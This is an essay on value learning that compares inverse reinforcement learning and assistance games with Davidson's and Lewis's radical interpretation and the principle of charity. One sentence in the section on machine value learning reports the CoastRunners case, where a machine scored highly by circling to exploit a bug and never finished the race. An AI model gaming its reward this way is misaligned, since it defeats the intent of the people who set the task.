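# Value learning as radical interpretation under the principle of charity

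## Why actions alone do not show what someone wants

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people want, often from what they do. Philosophers have studied much the same problem since the mid-twentieth century under the name of radical interpretation, which means working out what someone believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of these. In both fields, the difficulty starts with the fact that one action fits many accounts of the person who performed it.

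Ruth leaves home under a grey sky without an umbrella. A neighbour who sees her go, and who would like to know how she feels about getting wet, has at least these explanations to choose from:

| What Ruth expects | What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | To stay dry | Sensibly |
| Rain | To have her hands free; she does not mind getting wet | Sensibly |
| Rain | To get wet | Sensibly |
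| Rain | To stay dry | She forgets the umbrella |

Suppose Ruth's neighbour sees her go out without an umbrella. If he assumes that she has seen the forecast of rain and is not forgetful, her choice suggests that she does not mind getting wet. If he assumes that she hates getting wet, it suggests that she expects a dry day or was distracted. Under this principle, called the holism of belief and desire, an action is evidence about a person's desires only given their beliefs, and about their beliefs only given their desires.

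Let *q* be the chance of rain as Ruth sees it, *w* how bad a soaking would be for her, and *c* the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. If she weighs these up in the standard way, she leaves the umbrella behind whenever *q* × *w* is less than *c*. Suppose *c* is 1. If she hates getting wet (*w* = 10) but puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, *q* × *w* is 0.5 and she leaves it. If she barely minds getting wet (*w* = 1) but is 90 per cent sure of rain, *q* × *w* is 0.9 and she still leaves it. The neighbour can infer that the product is small, but not which factor made it so. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson wrote that any choice results from two unknowns, and that an observer who knew either one could calculate the other. He credited Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, with a way to separate the two by studying a whole pattern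 of choices among bets. Ramsey's method works only for someone whose preferences obey strict rules of rationality.

Watching Ruth for longer rules out some explanations but not all of them. Suppose that she never carries an umbrella for a whole year, even in a downpour. It is now unlikely that she just doesn't know about the weather, but she might still be indifferent to rain, like it, or be very absent-minded. The neighbour might notice that she runs for the bus shelter, but that needs explaining too, since she may be late. If he asks her and she says "I hate the rain", he has to assume that she means by those words what he would mean, and that she wants to tell him the truth. Davidson treated speech and choice as parallel here. Which sentences a person holds true depends both on what the sentences mean in that person's language and on what the person believes.

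The same holism was a problem for analytical behaviourism, the doctrine that having a belief or a desire just is having certain tendencies to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism*, a behaviourist proposes that believing one has a 2 p.m. dentist's appointment consists of tendencies such as arriving at the dentist's at 2 p.m. But arriving then can count towards that belief only if the person also wants to arrive at 2 p.m., so the definition still relies on a mental term, "wants", when it was meant to replace such terms. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that the problem is general, because part of what makes a state a belief is its connection with desire, and part of what makes a state a desire is its connection with belief. Schlosser also accepts that the circularity can be avoided by defining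 the whole set of states at once, by how each tends to bring about the others and the behaviour. That may repair the definition, but the neighbour still has to work out which set of states Ruth is in.

The forgotten umbrella introduces a third unknown, which is how well a person turns beliefs and desires into the action they call for. In that version of the story, Ruth expects rain and wants to stay dry, but she still leaves without an umbrella. Such mistakes would matter less if they were random, since they would then tend to average out over many observations. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, including inconsistency over time, an outsized aversion to losses, forgetfulness and limited planning. An observer who treats a regular mistake as a considered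 choice will infer a desire that the person does not have.

### Policy, reward function, planner and decomposition

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. A *reward function* represents the agent's desires or values by scoring states or actions according to how much the agent wants them. A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A *decomposition* is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. Watching an agent can reveal at most its policy.

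Armstrong and Mindermann put this in a minimal notation. The person's surroundings consist of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and transition probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. (With a reward function added, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty.) A reward function *R* gives every pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π gives an action for every state. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a decomposition of π is any pair (*p*, *R*) for which

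*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose Ruth sees a grey or a clear sky at her front door, takes or leaves her umbrella, and then is either dry or wet in the street. Her policy π is to leave the umbrella under either sky. One decomposition of π pairs a planner *p*₁ that always finds the best action with a reward function *R*₁ that scores wetness at zero and carrying an umbrella slightly below zero. Another pairs a planner *p*₂, under which Ruth forgets umbrellas, with a reward function *R*₂ that scores wetness at −1. Both pairs predict what Ruth will do tomorrow equally well, but a household robot trying to help her should leave her alone if *R*₁ is right and hand her an umbrella if *R*₂ is.

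The notation has no separate symbol for beliefs. If Ruth wrongly expects sunshine, *p* includes that error along with her forgetfulness, so the notation's two unknowns cover all three unknowns in the umbrella case. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows π and the surroundings completely, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. They prove that even then, every reward function belongs to some decomposition of the policy.

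### Machine value learning and radical interpretation

The engineering tradition grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a specified reward function. In chess the reward is easy to specify: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this field and its counterpart in economics, note that it is often far from clear what the reward should be for a task like scrambling an egg. A reward that looks right can also produce the wrong behaviour. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a machine meant to win races found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse* reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function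 from observed behaviour.

A machine could instead copy what people do, without assuming that they choose well. But a machine that copied Ruth perfectly would also forget umbrellas. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is more useful than copying when the machine must outperform people or work in new surroundings, or when people need to be able to interpret it. Economists independently reached the same conclusion about new surroundings. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour gave almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated what Danish car owners want, then used this to calculate how they would act under tax rates the country had not tried. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers'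 route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Such work assumes that people act to maximise an expected reward, with some noise.

The philosophical tradition goes back to W. V. O. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a translator among speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker assents. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speaker's answers support "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" equally well. Quine called this radical translation and concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. The full example is in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation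 and Radical Interpretation*.

Davidson, a former student of Quine's, turned this into radical interpretation in 1973. Davidson's interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. This requires working out the speaker's beliefs too, which the interpreter constrains with a "principle of charity", the assumption that the speaker is largely rational and right. A year later, Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) set a larger problem that also included desires. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. The task is to work out from these facts Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and the meanings of his sentences. This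 is Ruth's case with a language added and much better data, since a policy covers only what a person does in each situation, while Lewis's data include the state of Karl's brain.

### Finding out what someone wants, and what makes it true

How an observer could find out what Ruth wants is a different question from what makes it true that she wants it. The two are easy to confuse because much of the same vocabulary, such as talk of interpreters and evidence, is used for both. Engineers ask how to find out, whereas Lewis asked what makes it true: "how do the facts determine these facts?" He was explicit that this was not a real-life task of discovery. His all-knowing observer dramatises the question, so real observers' incomplete data and limited memory and stamina are irrelevant to it. Davidson similarly denied offering useful hints to working linguists. He pointed out that people who interpret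 one another in daily life make endless assumptions about what the others want and believe, and never have to start from as little as a radical interpreter does.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considered all the schemes that would assign beliefs and desires to people on the basis of their physical states. The best scheme is the one that conforms most closely, across a whole kind of creature, to the general principles that connect beliefs, desires, perception and behaviour. On his account, to desire fame is to be assigned that desire by the best scheme for one's kind. Lewis compared this to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of one model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a certain number in register 17. When a defective calculator of that model is in that state, the number is still in register 17, even though the state no longer plays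 its normal role, because that is what the state amounts to in the model generally. Likewise, Karl, the person being interpreted, might desire fame even though an interpreter who studied only him would not ascribe the desire to him.

Lewis assumed that two physically identical copies of Karl, the person being interpreted, could not differ in what they want. It is much harder to believe that two people who behave identically must want the same things. A Ruth who does not mind rain and a Ruth who always forgets her umbrella could leave the house in the same way every day of their lives. So if two reward functions fit Ruth's behaviour equally well, one of them may still be right, and facts about what goes on in her head may decide between them. It is also possible that nothing decides between them. Lewis allowed that several interpretations of Karl might tie for best and disagree about what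 he wants. Karl's desires would then be indeterminate to that extent, and there would be no single true reward function for an engineer to find.

An observer's assumptions also have a different status under the two questions. An engineer who thinks of Ruth's reward function as a hidden quantity will treat "people mostly do what serves their ends" as a hypothesis that could be false. For Lewis, principles of roughly this sort are part of the concept of a desire, and nothing that violated them badly enough would count as one. This is a deeper justification than the engineer has, but it doesn't provide a method for interpreting particular actions. Lewis's principles hold only for the most part, so a machine with a record of someone's car journeys must still decide whether a particular detour was a preference or a wrong turning. To do that, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative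 assumption*, which is an assumption about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation alone. This leaves open what an observer must assume about a person before that person's behaviour can count as evidence of what they value.

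## Assuming people choose nearly optimally: inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

The simplest way to infer what people want from their behaviour is to assume that they choose what serves their ends best, apart from some random noise. This fixes the planner in advance, so the reward function is the only unknown and an observer can estimate it from data. Few researchers who make this assumption think it is strictly true. They make it because it gives definite answers that anyone can check, and because rewards inferred this way have often predicted what people did later.

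### From perfect choice to noisy choice

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the person chooses optimally. It first describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and then looks for ways to pick one. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the proof. Suppose that reward depends only on the state a person is in. Let *P*₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the person's chosen actions, and *Pₐ* the same table for some alternative. Let *V* be the long-run value of each state, which is the reward there plus all later rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step.

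1. If the person chooses optimally, her actions lead on average to states at least as valuable as the alternatives would: *P*₁*V* ≥ *PₐV*.
2. The values depend on the rewards through *V* = *R* + γ*P*₁*V*, which gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives (*P*₁ − *Pₐ*)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every alternative.

The observer knows everything here except *R*, so the problem reduces to a list of linear inequalities. *R* = 0 satisfies all of them, since anything a person does is optimal if she wants nothing. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Rawat and Rust recount a later objection by Brian Ziebart and others that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and do not outperform every alternative. If a person takes the worse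 of two routes even once, the inequalities can hold only if she values the routes exactly equally.

The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a′*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *a′*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

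Suppose Ruth can walk to work through the park in 20 minutes or along the main road in 23, and she goes through the park on 88 mornings out of 100. If *d* is the difference in reward between the two routes, the formula reduces to *P*(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)). Then β*d* is the natural logarithm of the odds, 88/12, which is about 2. The data determine only this product. A β of 2 with a difference of 1 fits exactly as well as a β of 1 with a difference of 2, and watching Ruth for another thousand mornings would not show which is right.

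Researchers often set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for reward. This is harmless if the same β applies to all of a person's choices. Suppose Ruth also picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, which makes β*d* = 1. If β is the same for both kinds of choice, she cares twice as much about her route as about her drink. But if she chooses drinks less reliably, with half the β, she cares about both equally. A machine that had to sacrifice one for the other would therefore need the right β for each kind of choice.

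Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from a different starting point. They wanted to model real driving, where the data are noisy and imperfect, and they looked for the model that assumed least beyond the data. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Describe each possible path by a few features, such as minutes or hills. For Ruth, take minutes alone.
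2. Average the features over the observed paths. Ruth's average is 20.36 minutes.
3. Among all the probability distributions over paths that have this average, take the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. With two routes only one distribution fits, but a city's road network allows an enormous number.
4. In the resulting distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Read the weights as the reward. Ruth's weight is −2/3 per minute, so three extra minutes cost her 2.

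A computer finds the weights by starting from a guess, working out which paths a person with those weights would take, and adjusting the weights until the averages match. The fitted weights can then be used to predict choices in situations nobody has observed. If a new crossing cut the main road's disadvantage from 3 minutes to 1.5, the model predicts that Ruth would choose the park on 73 per cent of mornings.

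The form of the noise affects what an observer infers. Suppose the park contains two paths, the main road is a single path, and Ruth likes all three equally. If she applies the Boltzmann formula at the park gate, comparing the road with the best park path, she takes the road half the time and each park path a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy she takes each of the three a third of the time. So if she takes the road half the time, an observer using the first model infers that she is indifferent, while one using the second infers that she prefers the road. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian version of IRL had the first kind of noise, and therefore favoured routes with fewer branches. Ziebart's original method was biased towards risk in uncertain surroundings, a problem he and others corrected in 2010.

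### How well the assumption has worked

Much of the evidence in its favour comes from modelling how people choose routes. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers, and used it to infer a driver's next turn, route and destination. According to Rawat and Rust, the maximum-entropy approach correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the Pittsburgh taxi paths that the researchers had held back for testing. Google improved the routes in Google Maps by applying the same approach on a far larger scale, with a 360-million-parameter reward function that represents how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

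Route choice suits the method because people repeat the same journeys and soon learn which roads are slow. The method may not work as well for decisions that people make once or twice in a lifetime. Still, it has passed some harder tests. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which economists estimated rewards from only the control group of a field experiment, then accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

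The method also has good guarantees about how much data it needs. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the gap between the inferred model of behaviour and the best available one shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees were of order 1/√*n*, so making the gap ten times smaller could take a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. The new guarantee holds even if none of the candidate reward functions fits the person, but the estimate then converges on the candidate that best reproduces her behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what she wants.

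### The economists' version

Economists have estimated models of this kind since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard version and maximum-entropy IRL are the same model, interpreted differently. In the economists' interpretation, people always take the best option, but each option carries a bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see and that varies from one occasion to the next. If these hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the observed choices follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly. In the maximum-entropy interpretation, there are no hidden amounts, and people randomise as if they valued variety in their behaviour for its own sake. Kang shows that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two interpretations.

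The stories do differ about why Ruth takes the main road on the other 12 mornings. An economist would say she had a reason, perhaps a letter to post. In the early Bayesian version of IRL, she made a mistake. A machine that steered her back towards the park would help her if she had made a mistake but get in her way if she had a letter to post. The formula fits both explanations, so even someone who accepts near-optimality still has to decide which of Ruth's choices were errors.

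Researchers in both fields also have to assume something about what the person believes. According to Rawat and Rust, the common assumption is *rational expectations*: people's subjective probabilities match the true ones. IRL methods that learn directly from recorded sequences of states and actions make the same assumption implicitly. If we assume that Ruth's estimate of the chance of rain matches the actual chance, then leaving her umbrella behind on a wet morning looks like indifference to rain.

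Researchers can sometimes test whether people have rational expectations. A professional tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so economists have treated the reward as known and inferred what servers believe about the effects of their serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal play. If experts with so much practice and money at stake lack rational expectations, it is risky to assume that other people have them. Rawat and Rust add that people cannot be perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats everyone at chess, and that there is little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

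### Why a rational person's reward is still ambiguous

Even if Ruth is perfectly rational, her beliefs are accurate, and the observer knows her policy exactly, many reward functions fit that policy. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes this freedom by convention, requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. But a reward function that gives every state and action the same score still meets this requirement, and it makes any behaviour optimal.

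A subtler ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by adding

γ*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*).

What this adds on entering a state, it takes away on leaving. Over a whole path everything cancels except the term for the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. Her policy therefore stays the same. In Ruth's case, suppose that she dislikes the muddy park gate but enjoys the walk under the trees. Let *h* be 5 inside the park and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting by setting γ to 1:

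| Part of the journey | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to park, through the gate | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Park to office, under the trees | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Whole journey by the park | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole journey by the main road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the new reward function, Ruth loves the gate and dislikes the trees. With β at 1, both functions predict that she goes through the park 88 per cent of the time. Suppose the council moves the gate so that it leads directly to the office. The original function predicts that she will use it on 27 per cent of mornings, and the new one on 98 per cent. This ambiguity makes no difference until the surroundings change, which is when a reward function was supposed to be more useful than copying her behaviour.

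Rawat and Rust show how much is missing by counting knowns and unknowns. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, there are |*S*| × |*A*| rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |*S*| × (|*A*| − 1) independent numbers. The shortfall is one number per state, which is exactly what *h* supplies. One reward function that always fits perfectly is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which would mean that all Ruth wants at each step is to do what she tends to do.

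An observer who already knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state can infer the rest. If we know that the walk under the trees is worth 3 to Ruth, for instance, we can work out how she feels about the gate. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, economists used stopping as the anchor and set its reward to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly.

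A second environment is a safer source of information. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if an observer sees the same agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, the observer can determine the reward function up to a constant. Watching Ruth after the council moves the gate would provide that second environment. Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, and actions have deterministic outcomes, one method can separate it from the shaping term. In one demonstration, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy that copied the original behaviour failed completely, whereas an ant trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl. These remedies all assume that the agent chooses well, and they cannot test that assumption.

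Kim and colleagues loosen that requirement by replacing the noise formula with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. Each limit rules out some reward functions, so observing more people can only shrink the set that remains. If the demonstrators cover enough different situations, all the remaining rewards make the ideal policy nearly optimal, even when none of the demonstrators came close to it. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method gets arbitrarily close to the right rewards, while maximum-entropy estimation stays a fixed distance away because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. But someone has to supply the limits, which means judging how badly each person is doing before knowing what they are trying to do.

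### When the person knows that a machine is learning from her

The methods described so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than she would by showing it where the spare coffee is or explaining what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

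Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*, a set of actions for each player, *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, and transition probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ);
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that both players share;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ.

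At the start, the reward parameter θ is drawn at random, and only the human observes it. Both players then act at each step, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody programmed either aim.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees what she made, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that every θ is equally likely at the outset and that her θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, probably well above, and makes 90 paperclips,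 worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

In this framework, standard IRL is the robot's best policy when the human acts as though the robot did not exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this pair of policies is not always optimal. They also compare two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. The robot learned little from an expert's demonstration except where the highest reward was. A demonstration designed to teach visited several good areas, which gave the robot a more accurate estimate of rewards across the grid. They conclude that designers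 should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate with the robot.

What the human's action reveals about her desires therefore depends on what she expects the robot to conclude from it. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, a robot that believes it is watching an expert acting alone will infer that θ is exactly 0.5. But if she is teaching, her choice shows only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

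### Solving assistance games

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. The robot has to plan while uncertain about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two-player problem reduces to a single-agent one in which the robot's current probabilities for θ summarise all it needs to remember, but that problem is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Its method also works with models of a human who is not rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the simulated human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

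Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant does not know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person has in mind, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training it placed most blocks incorrectly, which reduced its reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

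With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a participant removed one misplaced block, it would remove others like it. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But the participants were copying a blueprint from the experimenters, so they had a more definite goal than people usually have in life, and the assistant had trained on other houses of the same general kind.

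*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee. In this version, the game repeats over many rounds, and the human's preference may change between them. The methods guarantee that the two players eventually do, on average, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) as well as the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

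However, the guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which gives it much more information than observing behaviour alone. The human must follow a prescribed learning rule, changing her strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover someone whose preferences change in response to what the assistant does.

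### Where the rationality assumption went

It may look as if assistance games do without the assumption that people choose nearly optimally, since the human can now explain, correct and answer questions. But the robot still has to get from her actions to θ. If it treats θ as uncertain and updates by the rules of probability, then after seeing her take action *a*ᴴ in state *s* it computes

*P*(θ | *s*, *a*ᴴ) ∝ πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) × *P*(θ).

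The term πᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) is a planner. It gives the probability that a person with reward parameters θ would take action *a*ᴴ in state *s*. The robot's designers must supply the planner or have the robot learn it from data. If it is wrong, more observation can make the robot more confident of the wrong θ.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compared several models of human builders with recordings of five real people. One model was near-optimal with some noise, an approximation to Boltzmann rationality. Another simply imitated the recordings, and a third combined imitation with planning towards the goal:

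| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House built after 3 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal with noise | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The near-optimal model was by far the worst at predicting what people did, and it built about three times as much as they did in the first three minutes. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the mixed model to train the assistant they tested on real people. So the most successful assistance game to date supplements Boltzmann rationality with recordings of people whose goals the experimenters already knew. These recordings let them see how goals turn into actions, but no such recordings exist for most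 of what people want.

The robot also has to identify whose reward function it is serving. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes IRL and its cooperative version as two different games. In IRL, the machine tries to reproduce whatever generated its data. In the cooperative game, it treats the data as hints from another player who knows the true reward. He thinks the cooperative game is better, but that it leaves the problem of human error unsolved. It also doesn't specify which part of the world the other player is. If a person labels a convincing plastic strawberry as a strawberry, the machine can treat the label as a mistake if it takes the other player to be the person, but it will conclude that plastic strawberries are wanted too if it takes the player to be the whole process that produced the labels.

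## Davidson's radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter takes a speaker to be largely rational and mostly right. Davidson thought this principle could not turn out to be false of anyone, because a creature that was not largely rational would have no beliefs or desires at all. An engineer's assumption that people choose nearly optimally is similar but stricter, and it could turn out to be false. If Davidson was right, anyone trying to work out what Ruth wants can assume something about her planner before watching her, though how much they can assume is an open question.

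The philosopher Neil Wilson named the "principle of charity", and Quine applied the idea to translation. Rabinowicz points out in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that Quine's version was less strict than Davidson's. Quine's translator assumes that the speakers think as she does, but she may give this up if another course makes the translation strikingly simpler. Davidson's interpreter does not have this option, because "charity is forced on us", as Davidson wrote in a passage that Thagard and Nisbett (1983) quote and attack in *Rationality and Charity*.

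### Why a believer has to be mostly rational

Davidson's argument starts from the point that nobody can have just one belief. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, gives the example of a woman who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not credit her with this belief unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid and that drawers have space inside them. Suppose Ruth talks about "rain" but thinks it rises from the pavement, leaves clothes dry and has nothing to do with clouds. The more odd beliefs like these she has, the less reason we have to say that her beliefs are about rain.

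To see Ruth's opening an umbrella as an action rather than a spasm, we also have to see it as serving something she wanted in a way she expected to work. Ludwig accepts that this establishes only a minimum, which a person could meet while reasoning badly most of the time. To argue for the stronger claim that agents are "largely rational", he asks us to imagine someone gradually becoming less coherent. Ruth says it is pouring and holds her umbrella over her head, closed. She says she is going to work and walks into the river. When someone asks whether she is wet, she answers yes and no, and acts on neither answer. "Agent" is a vague word, so there is no exact point at which she stops being one, but eventually attributing beliefs and desires to her explains nothing.

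According to Ludwig, the reason is that we use these concepts to predict what people will do. It is practically impossible to predict where a man will be at noon tomorrow from the physics of his body, but easy if we know that he intends to keep a lunch appointment. We can make such predictions from people's beliefs and desires only because people mostly act sensibly on them.

This argument depends on judgements about imagined cases, and nobody has said how much rationality "largely" requires. Stephen Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard, to try to show that being largely rational requires no particular inferences. Ludwig doubts that the story makes sense. These people would need our concepts to draw our hard inferences, and we do not credit someone with a concept if she cannot follow the simplest inferences that involve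 it. A person who cannot get from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" does not have our concept of "and". This is a good reply about very simple inferences, but people could still be bad at everything more complicated.

Davidson also inferred that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, because rationality guides us in ascribing beliefs but plays no part in physical descriptions. In *Mental Events*, he used this to argue that at least some mental events are physical events, although he called the proof conditional at best because he had not supported two of its premises. If he was right, Ruth's noticing the rain may be an event in her brain, but an observer would have no strict law for identifying which brain events are noticings of rain.

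### Coherence and correspondence

In later work Davidson divided charity into two principles. Under the *principle of coherence*, the interpreter finds the person's attitudes largely consistent and her actions largely reasonable given those attitudes. Under the *principle of correspondence*, the interpreter takes her to be mostly right about the world around her. The argument about agency supports only coherence, because a victim of Descartes's evil demon, who is deceived about everything he perceives, might still reason perfectly.

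An interpreter who does not know the speaker's language needs the assumption of correspondence. Suppose the neighbour does not know Ruth's language, and Ruth holds the sentence "Sapa" true whenever it is raining. "Sapa" might mean that it is raining, or that the sun is out if Ruth is wrong about the weather every time. Ludwig finds three versions of the assumption that rules out the second reading: that speakers largely agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that the beliefs their surroundings prompt in them are mostly true. He argues that only the third lets the neighbour start to work out what Ruth means. If Ruth's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true, a belief she forms whenever it rains is probably about rain, and "Sapa" probably expresses that belief.

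Ludwig reconstructs Davidson's defence of correspondence roughly as follows:

1. Language is by its nature a means of communication, so other people must be able to find out what a speaker means from public evidence.
2. A radical interpreter could therefore interpret any speaker correctly from public evidence.
3. She could do this only if she were justified in taking the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings to be mostly true.
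4. So she is justified in taking this to be true of any speaker.

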